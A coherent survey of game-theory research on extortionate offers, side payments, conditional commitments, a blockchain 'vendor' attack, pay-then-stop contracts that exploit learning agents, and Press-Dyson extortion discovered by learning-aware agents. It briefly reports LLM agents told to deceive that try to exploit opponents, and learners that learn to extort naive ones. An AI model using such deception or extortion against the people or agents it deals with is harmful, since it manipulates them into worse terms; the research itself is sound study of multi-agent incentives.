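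These offers can still produce cooperation. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One player acting alone would have to pay the other more than 3 to cooperate, leaving the payer with less than 2. But suppose each promises the other 3 for cooperating, on condition that the other makes the same promise. A lone defector now gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 3, so cooperating is never worse than defecting. The players can reach this agreement even if neither can threaten the other.

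Outsiders can also profit without threatening anyone. In Bono and Wolpert's main example, a little-known phone maker buys a contract from an outsider, and the contract's payout depends on how many phones the phone maker and a rival produce. The contract raises the phone maker's profit from $1 million to about $1.5 million and earns the outsider about $160,000, while the rival loses about $167,000. The offer is not extortionate because the phone maker can refuse it and carry on as before.

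The pressure is greater when the outsider can sign contracts with both players. Bono and Wolpert describe cases where each player gains by signing, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had signed. The outsider profits by creating this prisoner's dilemma. When players sign one after another, the outsider may also be able to charge them for going first.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. According to a news report on their work, *How to make money from those about to play a game* (2015), Bono and Wolpert asked why such firms are not already "wreaking havoc on real markets". They suggested several explanations but left the question for further study.

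### Counter-offers and rival manipulators

Row can defend himself by making a deal with Column. In Ramírez and colleagues' version, he tells her that he will refuse the outsider's demand and pay her 2 for playing Right. Including both promises, the payoffs are:

| Row refuses and pays Column | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 14 | 9, 15 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 8, 12 |

Top is now Row's dominant action and Right is Column's. Row collects 2 from the outsider and passes it on to Column, so he gets 9, she gets 15, and the outsider loses 2. Row is 1 worse off than if the outsider had never appeared, but 2 better off than if he had paid the fee. An outsider who expects this counter-offer has no reason to make the original offer.

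Row could do even better by offering Column less. Column needs just over 1 to prefer Right to Left, and offering her only that would leave Row with nearly 10.

But the outsider can adapt by promising just over 1 instead of 2. Row's cheapest counter-offer then leaves Row with about 9, so Row would rather pay a fee of slightly less than 1. In this game, the counter-offer therefore cuts the largest fee the outsider can charge from nearly 5 to nearly 1, but doesn't eliminate it.

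The defence also requires Row to reach Column after the outsider has committed himself but before the game starts. Row's promise must be binding too, because otherwise he could keep the money after Column had played Right. If Row can bind himself in this way, he might instead commit to playing Bottom, which would make the outsider's promise harmless.

A manipulator can also be extorted. Suppose a second outsider demands 2 from the first and threatens otherwise to pay Column 2 for playing Right if Row refuses the first outsider's offer. If the first outsider does not pay, Column will respond to a refusal by playing Right, so Row can refuse, play Top and get 11. Column gets 15, and each outsider loses 2. If the first outsider pays, Row still pays the fee of 3, so the first outsider makes a profit of 1 and is better off paying.

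The second outsider could demand much more. The first outsider would lose 2 by refusing, so he would pay up to nearly 5, even though he collects only 3 from Row. He is vulnerable because he can no longer withdraw his promise. If he had foreseen the demand, he would not have made the offer to Row. But once he has made it, the demand does not help Row, who still pays the fee and ends with 7.

### What simulated learners did

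Ramírez and colleagues also simulated agents that learn how to respond. Row had four plans, which combined accepting or refusing with playing Top or Bottom. Column also had four, each specifying what she would play if Row accepted and if he refused. The agents learned using multiplicative weights or its continuous-time version, replicator dynamics, in which a plan's share grows when its payoff is above average. The two methods gave the same results.

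| Situation | Rational players | Simulated learners | Learners' payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column makes the offer | Row pays | Row refuses | 6, 12 |
| An outsider makes the offer | Row pays | Row refuses | 6, 14 |
| Row makes the counter-offer | Row refuses | Row refuses | 9, 15 |
| The second outsider's promise is in force | Row refuses | Row refuses | 11, 15 |

In the two basic cases, Row refuses to pay, even though paying would have given a rational player 7. Ramírez and colleagues explain that refusing and playing Top does better on average against all of Column's possible plans.

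Suppose Column starts by using her four plans equally often. If Row accepts and plays Bottom, he gets 7 when she plays Right and 2 when she plays Left, an average of 4.5. If he refuses and plays Top, he gets 11 or 6, an average of 8.5, so he learns to refuse.

Column then learns that Left is her best reply after a refusal, and Row's payoff falls to 6. Accepting would now be better for him, but only if Column would respond by playing Right more than 80% of the time. The prediction for rational players assumes that she always would. But Row now rarely accepts, so Column gets too little experience to learn this response and may still plan to play Left some of the time.

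A lower fee would not change this initial push towards refusal. Against a Column who uses all four plans equally, Row gets 7.5 − *f* on average by accepting and playing Bottom, and 6.5 + *p* by refusing and playing Top. The promise *p* must be more than 1 to work, so refusing looks better at first whatever the fee. The fee could still affect where the agents end up, because both continue to learn.

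These results are weak evidence that learners resist extortion. Refusing leaves Row with 6, which is less than he would get by paying and 4 less than he would get without the offer. He also does not refuse in order to discourage future demands. An outsider who kept losing 2 might give up, and Row would then return to 10, but the simulations cannot test this because the offer is fixed. When Column makes the offer, she has no such reason to give up, since she gets 12 if Row refuses and only 10 if she makes no offer.

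The outcome may also depend on what the agents have already learned. Bottom and Right are the best actions both in the base game and after Row pays. If Column had learned to play Right in the base game and still played Right after Row paid, Row would get 7 by paying. Once Column had also learned to play Left after a refusal, paying would be Row's better choice. An agent that could work this out from the payoff tables might pay immediately, so better reasoning could make an agent easier to extort.

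The simulations also undermine the second outsider's demand. If Row will refuse anyway, the first outsider loses 2 whatever he does, and paying the second outsider would only double his loss.

### How side payments can destroy a good equilibrium

In the basic extortion model, Row can only accept or refuse. Jackson and Wilkie study a model in which every player can make binding promises. All players simultaneously announce side payments, which no one can veto, and then play the game. A player can promise to give money to others but cannot take it from them.

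Jackson and Wilkie show that letting players pay each other can fail to produce an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write or enforce. Many economists would expect the players to reach an efficient outcome under those conditions. Jackson and Wilkie also show that side payments can destroy an efficient equilibrium that existed without them.

Their result depends on each player's solo payoff, which is the most a player could secure if it were the only one able to promise payments. If its promises lead to a game with several equilibria, the definition assumes the one that is worst for that player. In symbols, player *i*'s solo payoff is

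sup over *tᵢ* of [min over *μ* in NE(*tᵢ*) of EUᵢ(*μ*, *tᵢ*)],

where *tᵢ* is the set of payments that player *i* promises, NE(*tᵢ*) is the set of equilibria of the resulting game, and EUᵢ is the player's expected payoff after payments. The supremum (sup) is the level that the player can get as close to as it likes.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that in a two-player game, an equilibrium in which the players do not randomise survives the introduction of side payments if and only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. One of their examples is the following game.

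| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up and Left form an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 4. But Row prefers Middle and Centre, which gives him 3. Suppose only Row can promise payments, and he promises Column 2.1 if they play Up and Centre, 0.1 for Middle and Centre, and 3.1 for Down and Centre.

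| With Row's promises | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | −2.1, 2.1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | −3.1, 3.1 | 0, 3 |

Centre is now Column's best action whatever Row does. Row's best reply is Middle, so he gets 2.9 and Column gets 0.1. He never pays the two large amounts, because they apply only to outcomes that do not occur. He can get as close to 3 as he likes by making the payments slightly smaller, so his solo payoff is 3. Column's solo payoff is also 3, because she can use the same method to reach Down and Right.

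The efficient equilibrium does not survive, because it gives each player only 2 and either player can get nearly 3 by deviating. Whatever Column promises, Row can cancel it by promising to return every payment she has promised him. He can then add the promises from the table, and the result is the same as if he alone had made promises. Column can do the same to him. An equilibrium without randomization would therefore have to give each player at least 3, but no outcome has a total above 4. In the only equilibria left, the players choose their promises at random.

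The base game of the extortion model fails the same test. Column's solo payoff is 13, which she can approach by paying Row just over 1 to play Top, but she gets only 10 in the original equilibrium. That equilibrium would therefore not survive if both players could promise side payments, even if neither could demand a fee.

Whether side payments solve the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's versions, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −1. One player can pay the other just over 1 for cooperating, then defect and keep nearly 3. That is more than the 2 from cooperating, so the players cannot sustain mutual cooperation.

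In another version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. The solo payoff is again 3, but mutual cooperation now gives each player as much, and Jackson and Wilkie find an equilibrium in which both cooperate. Such an equilibrium also exists in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A player who pays the other 1 to cooperate and then defects gets 0 − 1 = −1, no more than from mutual cooperation. Side payments therefore leave the prisoner's dilemma unsolved only for some payoffs.

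With three or more players, every equilibrium in which the players do not randomise remains possible, even if it is inefficient, because players can make commitments that are expensive to cancel. Suppose a player promises each of the others a large sum *M* if it takes a certain action itself. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising to pay *M* back, but in a three-player game, a player cancelling it has to pay back 2*M* and receives only *M*.

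The third player can be an outsider with no actions in the game and no other stake in the result. Two players can use such an outsider to hold each other to an efficient outcome, provided the outcome is at least as good for both as some equilibrium of the original game. But these results assume that players deviate one at a time. Jackson and Wilkie note that if all the players but one could coordinate their promises, they could jointly cancel the remaining player's commitments, and the problems of the two-player case would return.

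## Commitments that depend on other agents' commitments

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, all players announce their promises at the same time. A player that can commit before the others often does better, and it may do better still if its commitment depends on what they commit to afterwards. In one example, such a commitment gives a single seller the entire value of a sale.

### Cutting branches from a game tree

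*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) covers both kinds of commitment in one model. It represents a game as a tree, where each branching point belongs to the player who moves there and each end point lists the players' payoffs. A player with a contract move can cut off some of its own branches before play starts, making those choices impossible later. It must leave itself at least one branch at every point, and it must make the same cut at any two points it won't be able to tell apart during play. Nobody else needs to accept these contracts, so they are commitments in the sense used so far.

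*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates a cut with a deliberately extreme game. Agent 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to agent 1, who can then trigger a nuclear war that is disastrous for both. Without commitments, the threat of war is not credible, so agent 2 keeps the coin. If agent 1 first cuts from the game tree the peaceful branch that follows agent 2 keeping the coin, then keeping it leads only to war, so agent 2 hands it over.

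Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm (the leader) that commits first and a rival (the follower) that responds. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract move produces exactly the Stackelberg outcome. Having the first contract move never hurts a player, because the player can always choose to cut no moves from the game.

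Sometimes it does not help either. The base game from the discussion of extortion is an example, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Row prefers Bottom whatever Column does. Column gets 10 if she commits to Right, the same as she would get without committing, and 6 if she commits to Left.

Now suppose Column can commit after Row, and her commitment can depend on his. She commits to playing Right if he commits to Top, and Left otherwise. Row gets 9 if he commits to Top and at most 5 if he doesn't, so he commits to Top and Column gets 13. She has gained 3 and he has lost 1, without any payment between them.

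This is a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader announces a response to every strategy the follower might choose. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that the two-player version is equivalent to giving both players a contract move, with the leader's coming first. Row's own commitment must be binding, because if he could only promise to play Top, he would switch to Bottom once Column was bound to play Right.

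For two players who can see all earlier moves, the researchers also work out which outcomes the leader can bring about. Write *x*₂ for the follower's payoff in outcome *x*. At a point where the leader moves, it can induce any outcome *x* further down the tree if it can already induce some other outcome *y* with

*y*₂ < *x*₂.

The leader threatens *y* and the follower accepts *x*. A responder with a veto is guaranteed its fallback payoff, but here the follower is guaranteed only the lowest payoff the leader can hold it to. For Row, that is 5 instead of 10. If Column could also charge a fee for playing Right, she could ask for nearly 5, the same limit as for an extortionate offer.

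Conditional commitments can also help both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader that commits unconditionally to cooperating gives the follower a reason to defect. But if the leader commits to cooperating when the follower commits to cooperating, and to defecting otherwise, both get −1 instead of the −2 they would get from mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to work by Kalai and others in 2010.

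The equal split depends on Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's assumption that players do not randomise, which leaves the leader with only two actions. If players could randomise, the leader could promise to cooperate with a probability just above one half. A follower that cooperated would expect slightly more than −2, so it would still comply, and the leader would get almost −0.5. The leader would gain, but the total payoff would fall from −2 under mutual cooperation to about −2.5.

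### How one vendor takes everything

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies absolute commitments, which their maker cannot revoke and which can depend on the commitments of others. In the paper's example, several vendors along a one-way boardwalk sell identical popsicles that cost them nothing to make. A popsicle is worth 1 to a buyer at the first vendor and less at each vendor after that. The vendors represent the operators who process successive batches of transactions on a blockchain, and the buyer represents a user waiting to trade.

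Suppose each step leaves 90% of the value. Without commitments, vendor 1 charges 0.1 and vendor 2 charges nothing. The buyer gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from vendor 1 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 from vendor 2. Vendor 1 earns at most 0.1, and committing to a higher price would not help because vendor 2 could undercut it.

Now let everyone make absolute commitments, starting with vendor 1, then the other vendors in order, and finally the buyer. Vendor 1 commits to the following rule:

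- If any other vendor commits to a price below 1, vendor 1 gives its popsicle away.
- If all the others commit to a price of 1, and the buyer commits to choosing vendor 1 and making it a side payment of 1, vendor 1 sets its posted price to 0.
- In any other case, vendor 1 charges 1.

The side payment matters because the model assumes that vendors lose part of what they collect through posted prices.

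The buyer, who commits last, complies because it cannot gain by refusing vendor 1's terms when all the other vendors charge 1. It is left with 0 whether it buys from one of them, buys from vendor 1 at the posted price of 1, or accepts vendor 1's terms.

Vendor 2 might try to attract the buyer by charging 0.5, an offer worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the buyer. Vendor 1 would then give its popsicle away, which is worth 1 to the buyer. Even a free popsicle from vendor 2 would be worth only 0.9. Vendor 2 therefore earns nothing whether it undercuts or complies, and the same is true of every vendor further along.

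| | Vendor 1 | Other vendors | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | Up to 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Everyone complies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor 2 charges 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Vendor 1 gets the whole value, so it has no reason to deviate, and the outcome is an equilibrium. Its offer to the buyer is extortionate in the earlier sense, because the buyer would have had 0.9 without it. The other vendors help enforce it and lose nothing, because competition had already reduced their profits to zero.

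But the rivals gain nothing by complying either, which makes the scheme fragile. Theorists often assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes this convention in its definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Learners may not follow it. A vendor that learned by multiplicative weights, and started with even odds of complying and undercutting, would stay at even odds because it earns 0 either way. With nine such rivals, all nine would comply at the same time only 0.2% of the time. Even if the buyer always cooperated, vendor 1 would average 0.002, far less than the 0.1 it could earn without the commitment. To break even, vendor 1 would need each rival to comply about 77% of the time.

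Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that vendor 1 could share a little of its gain. Paying 0.01 to the buyer and to each of nine rivals would leave it with 0.90. If it still paid the buyer but gave 0.01 to only one rival, chosen by lottery, it would keep 0.98. Each rival would then expect only about 0.001 for complying, and a learner might take a long time to notice so small a gain. Landis and Schwartzbach do not think anyone could carry out this attack on current blockchains, but they worry that more capable ones may allow it.

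### Games that these commitments cannot change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when all players can make absolute commitments, whatever order they commit in. The vendor game is not Stackelberg resilient whenever the buyer loses value by walking further. The game between Row and Column is not resilient either, because Column gets 13 instead of 10 if she commits first.

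Resilience is easy to establish when the equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, because nobody can gain from a threat. Researchers mostly have to check other games one at a time. Landis and Schwartzbach did this for two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and found that only one is resilient.

In the scheme that fails, both sides pay a deposit, the seller sends an item, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. An automatic check settles any dispute, and the side at fault loses its deposit. Suppose the price is 6, the deposit is 3, and the item is worth 10 to the buyer and 2 to the seller. In an honest sale, each side gains 4. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right item. A buyer that complies gets the right item but loses its deposit, so it ends with 10 − 6 − 3 = 1, which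 is better than the 0 it would get by refusing.

The seller gains 4 either way, because the lost deposit does not go to the seller. The attack therefore works only if the seller chooses to hurt the buyer when both options pay the seller the same. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, state this assumption and call such players "weakly malicious". The assumption is cautious for testing security, but it may overstate the danger from agents that care only about their own reward.

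The resilient scheme sends disputes to an outside arbiter that is right more than half the time, but not always. If the seller forced the buyer into a false dispute, the arbiter might wrongly rule against the seller, and that risk removes the seller's reason to try. Landis and Schwartzbach leave open how to design resilient schemes in general.

They prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit stays resilient when fewer can. The converse is not true, as one of their examples with three agents shows. Agent A moves first. If A goes left, C moves next, and if A goes right, B does. The numbers rank each agent's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

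| Moves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left, C left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A left, C right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A right, B left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A right, B right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, A goes right and B goes left, which is the best outcome for both B and C. No agent can change this by committing alone. But if A commits first and B second, A can commit to going left unless B commits to going right. If B refused, C would go right and B would get its worst outcome. B therefore complies, which gives A its best outcome and C its worst.

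### The order of commitments, visibility and computing power

C can protect B in this game, but only by committing before A does. C commits to going left if A makes its threat, so that B would get its second-best outcome by refusing. The threat would then fail and leave A worse off than if it had made no threat. If C commits last, it can't help, because B has already chosen by then, and if B has refused, C prefers to go right. B knows this and gives in to A.

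In the game between Row and Column, Row is safe if he commits first. He commits to Bottom, Column's best reply is Right, and both get 10. In the model, the players commit in a fixed order, so it doesn't cover what happens if both try to lead. Suppose Row commits to Bottom while Column commits to Left unless Row commits to Top, and neither sees the other's commitment in time. They end up at Bottom and Left with payoffs of 5 and 6, and both would have been better off without any commitments.

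Learning agents have had a similar problem in the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome follows if neither does. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied pairs of learners that could predict each other's play and took each other's learning into account. They reliably cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken they sometimes reached the worst outcome for both. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in repeated chicken, an agent that anticipated its opponent's learning got its preferred outcome against a simpler learner. When it played another agent that tried to shape its opponent, neither gave way. These agents had no way to bind themselves, so the experiments support the concern about rival leaders only by analogy.

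For a conditional commitment to work, the follower has to see the leader's commitment before making its own, and the leader's commitment has to be able to respond to the follower's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that choose their actions after receiving information about each other. Without this information, the players are back in the original game. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. Limiting what agents can see would therefore weaken conditional threats, but it could also prevent useful agreements. Partial inspection also carries risks, since *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that commitments to a program are less reliable if its owner can change it after others have inspected it.

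The theory also assumes that players can work out the consequences of every possible commitment. An agent with ten two-way choices can keep the left branch, the right branch or both at each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible cuts. If the follower also has 59,049 cuts, a conditional commitment has to specify one of the leader's cuts for each of them. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach nevertheless found a fast algorithm for games where players see all earlier moves and there are two contract moves. With hidden information, finding the equilibrium is NP-complete even with three players and one contract move. With an unlimited number of contract moves, it is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory), even if nothing is hidden.

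These results describe the hardest cases. Vendor 1's rule, by contrast, takes three lines, and its designers found it without searching through every alternative. A leader also doesn't need to understand every contract a follower might write, because it can demand one particular contract and treat anything else as a refusal.

### No learner is known to have found one

There appears to be no experiment in which a learning agent discovered a commitment like vendor 1's by itself. The support for this form of exploitation is theoretical. Even ordinary contracts that LLM agents negotiate and carry out themselves are "largely unexplored", according to Wyse and colleagues.

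Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that deployed agents will compete to become the "Stackelberg player", but they do not test this prediction. They also say that learning agents have already converged to contracts that give the proposer nearly all the gain. Christoffersen and colleagues reported only total reward in their contract experiments, so those experiments do not establish this.

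Some learners have come close to parts of the strategy. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how an agent can learn to steer a no-regret learner towards the Stackelberg outcome over repeated play, but this is ordinary leadership, in which the leader's commitment does not depend on the follower's. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to make conditional commitments, and the agents often settled on plans that benefited everyone. But a plan bound the agents only if all of them agreed to it, and a single refusal returned them to ordinary play, so no agent could have learned to use a binding threat against those who refused.

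The closest test with language models, which had fewer restrictions, is in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read their opponent's program before choosing moves. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, and could rewrite their programs after each of ten rounds. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they took only a moderate amount from cooperative ones. One wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and picked the move with the best result. That program predicted what the opponent would do, whereas vendor 1's commitment changes what the others have reason to do. Neither agent could move first, since both submitted their programs before either ran, and with only two players, an agent could not use one opponent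 to put pressure on another.

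## Exploiting learners who accept bad terms

Vendor 1's commitment works against players who think through every threat and see that they can do no better than comply. A proposer facing a learning agent has a simpler option. It can pay well for a while and then stop. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a standard type of contract, no other payment schedule earns the proposer more from a mean-based learner.

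### Pay well, then pay nothing

A principal hires an agent for many rounds of work. Each round ends in success, which is worth 1 to her, or failure, which is worth nothing. She cannot see how hard the agent works, so she pays it a share α of each success. The agent has three actions.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
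| Low effort | 1/6 | 1/2 | α/2 − 1/6 |
| High effort | 1/2 | 1 | α − 1/2 |

Low effort is better for the agent than no effort if α is above 1/3, and high effort is better than low effort if α is above 2/3. If the principal sets α just over 1/3, the agent's low effort succeeds half the time and she keeps about 2/3 of each success, so she earns about 1/3 per round. If she sets α just over 2/3, the agent's high effort always succeeds and she keeps about 1/3 of each success, so she earns about the same. No fixed contract earns her more. The agent, however, gets almost nothing from the first contract and about 1/6 per round from the second.

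Now suppose the game lasts 120 rounds, and the principal pays just over 2/3 for the first 60 and nothing after that. A mean-based learner favours the action that would have earned the most in total if the agent had used it in every round so far.

| After round | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

During the first 60 rounds, high effort is slightly ahead because the pay is slightly above 2/3. The agent earns 10 and the principal earns 20. When the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and immediately falls behind. Low effort loses 1/6 per round, so its total stays above zero until the end. The agent therefore works for 60 rounds without pay and loses the 10 it had earned, while the principal collects another 30.

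She ends with 50, or 5/12 per round, compared with 40 from the best fixed contract. In a game of *T* rounds, the agent gains *T*/12 early on and loses all of it through the unpaid work.

The agent could have avoided this by stopping work when the pay stopped. It would then have kept its 10, and the principal would have ended with 20, half of what a fixed contract would have earned her. Her plan therefore depends on knowing how the agent learns.

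The agent's fallback payoff is 0, because it can always make no effort. Over the whole game it earns exactly 0, as a responder does under the most one-sided offer. But in every round of the second half, it accepts terms worse than its fallback, which a rational responder would never do. How much the agent loses overall depends on which fixed contract it would otherwise have had. It would have earned 20 under the one that pays 2/3 and nothing under the one that pays 1/3, and the principal is indifferent between them.

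These figures assume the agent has time to settle on the leading action. With multiplicative weights and the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, 60 rounds would be too few, because the agent would still choose no effort about 16% of the time. The theorem is about long games and also assumes the principal knows the costs and chances of success, though she could learn them by trying different contracts. She does not have to watch what the agent does, since she can fix the whole schedule in advance.

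The proof works because a mean-based agent responds to its average pay so far. In the example, that average is 2/3 after round 60 and falls by round 120 to 1/3, the level at which the agent would stop working. Guruganesh and colleagues start from any payment schedule and rewrite it in steps that never lower the principal's profit. If the agent takes the same action throughout a period, the principal can replace the payments in that period with their average. If the agent is indifferent between two actions, a tiny bonus makes it choose the more productive one. Any payment made while average pay is falling helps the principal more if made earlier, when it can prolong the period of higher effort. These changes leave one fixed contract followed by no pay.

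This result covers contracts that pay a fixed share of the reward. When a contract can set a separate payment for each of several outcomes, the principal can sometimes earn more than with a pay-then-stop contract. In one case with four actions and four outcomes, the researchers found a more complicated schedule that earns at least 0.764 per round, while the best pay-then-stop contract earns at most 0.753.

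### Swap regret and the end date

After 120 rounds, the agent has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and its best single action would also have earned 0. The no-regret guarantee can therefore hold even though the agent worked without pay for half the game.

Swap regret captures this loss, because the agent would have ended with 10 instead of 0 if it had replaced every use of low effort with no effort. A no-swap-regret learner would not miss a gain this large in a long game, so the scheme fails against it. Using earlier results on repeated games, Guruganesh and colleagues conclude that no contract that changes over time can earn more from such a learner than the best fixed contract.

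The principal also needs to know when the game will end. If it ends after round 60, she has gained nothing over a fixed contract. If it continues beyond round 120 and she still pays nothing, the agent stops working. By round 240 she would have 50, compared with 80 from a fixed contract.

She could instead start paying just over 1/3 after round 120. This would keep the agent at low effort and earn her 1/3 per round, the same as a fixed contract. Her lead would stay at 10, which is 25% of the fixed contract's total at round 120, 12.5% at round 240 and about 6% at round 480. To repeat the trick, she would first have to raise the agent's average pay again. Even if she gave the agent the full value of every success, this would take another 120 rounds, during which she would earn nothing.

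The researchers prove that for any percentage lead the principal wants, she cannot guarantee it for every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. In this example, their proof requires the latest date to be e^(1/(2ε)) times the earliest, where ε is the lead as a fraction. For a lead of 10%, that is about 148 times, though the true threshold may be much lower. The researchers also show that the principal can keep some small lead for any finite range.

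### When both sides gain

An agent that works without pay at the end may still be better off than under a fixed contract. Suppose it has four actions.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Low effort | 0.025 | 1/4 |
| Medium effort | 0.175 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 0.575 | 1 |

The best fixed contract pays the agent just over 0.1 for a success. Under it, the agent makes a low effort and gains almost nothing, while the principal earns 0.225 per round.

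The best pay-then-stop contract pays just over 0.8 for three quarters of the game, while the agent puts in high effort and gains 0.225 per round. The agent then puts in medium effort without pay and loses 0.175 per round, so its average over the whole game is 0.125. The principal earns 0.2 per round at first and 0.5 later, an average of 0.275. Both sides gain because the agent works much harder than under the best fixed contract. The unpaid period makes it profitable for the principal to pay for that effort.

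A no-swap-regret learner would do worse here, because the principal would offer it the best fixed contract, which would leave it with almost nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that as the number of actions grows, both sides' gains over the best fixed contract can become arbitrarily large, and that such cases do not depend on exact payoffs. They contrast this with auctions, where a seller who knows a buyer is a mean-based learner can take the buyer's entire gain.

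### Extortion in repeated games

People worked out the pay-then-stop contract by analysing the learner, but other research shows that learning agents can find ways to exploit a learner on their own. In this research, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma many times without contracts, and each can transfer reward only through its choice to cooperate or defect. The results therefore show whether agents can discover terms that a learner will come to accept, but not whether they would write those terms into a contract.

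William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced the relevant strategies in 2012. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Each payoff is 2 higher than in the earlier version.

An extortionate strategy looks only at the previous round. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give its general formula, which with these payoffs becomes:

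| Previous round | Extorter's probability of cooperating | With χ = 2 and φ = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 4/5 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1 − φ(1 + 2χ) | 0 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | φ(χ + 2) | 4/5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The extorter's average payoff will be χ times the co-player's, where χ is at least 1. The number φ, which must be above 0 and at most 1/(1 + 2χ), sets how strongly the extorter reacts to the previous round. With the values in the last column, the extorter cooperates four times out of five after the co-player cooperates, and never after the co-player defects.

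In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 and can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 back in the next round, a net gain of 0.6. The extorter receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, a net gain of 1.2.

| How often the co-player cooperates | Extorter's average payoff | Co-player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
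| Always | 1.2 | 0.6 |

When a learner tries cooperating more often, its payoff rises, so it cooperates more and more until it always does. Its payoff is then 0.6, although it would have received 1 from a partner that always cooperated in return.

A greedier extorter, with χ = 10 and the largest possible φ, cooperates about 57% of the time after the co-player has cooperated. If the co-player always cooperates, the extorter gets about 1.43 and the co-player about 0.14. But a learning co-player gains so little from cooperating that it may take a long time to learn to do so, just as a responder is slow to learn to accept a contract with a high fee.

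For the co-player, Press and Dyson's "extortion" is closer to a one-sided offer than to an extortionate one. The co-player gets more than the 0 it would receive if both players defected, which is where ordinary learners usually end up.

### Agents that learn to extort

Meulemans and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. Naive learners adjusted their behaviour after each batch of games to raise their own reward, without considering that the other player might be steering them. Learning-aware agents tried to maximise their reward over a whole series of games, as the naive learners kept changing. They could therefore discover that their actions in one game affected how a naive learner played the next.

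The researchers began with a simplified version in which a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. They calculated expected rewards exactly, so chance played no part in the learning. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners even if they started out always defecting. Their policies also matched Press and Dyson's formula far more closely than randomly chosen policies did.

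The naive learners gave in, but the simulated learners that faced extortionate offers refused to pay. One likely reason is that those offers were fixed, while a learning-aware agent can adjust its policy until the learner responds.

The researchers then let two extorters play each other, and both became cooperative. In the example with χ = 2, if both extorters start by cooperating, cooperation soon dies out because each reciprocates only 80% of the time. By the tenth round after the start, each cooperates with a probability of about 11%. But each extorter faces the same incentive that it created for the naive learner, since cooperating gives up 1 and brings back an expected 1.6, and as both respond to this incentive, they cooperate more.

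Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate when they trained with a mixture of naive learners and each other, but they had to learn to exploit the naive learners first. Agents that trained only with each other remained stuck in mutual defection, because none could watch another learn and discover that its own behaviour might encourage others to cooperate.

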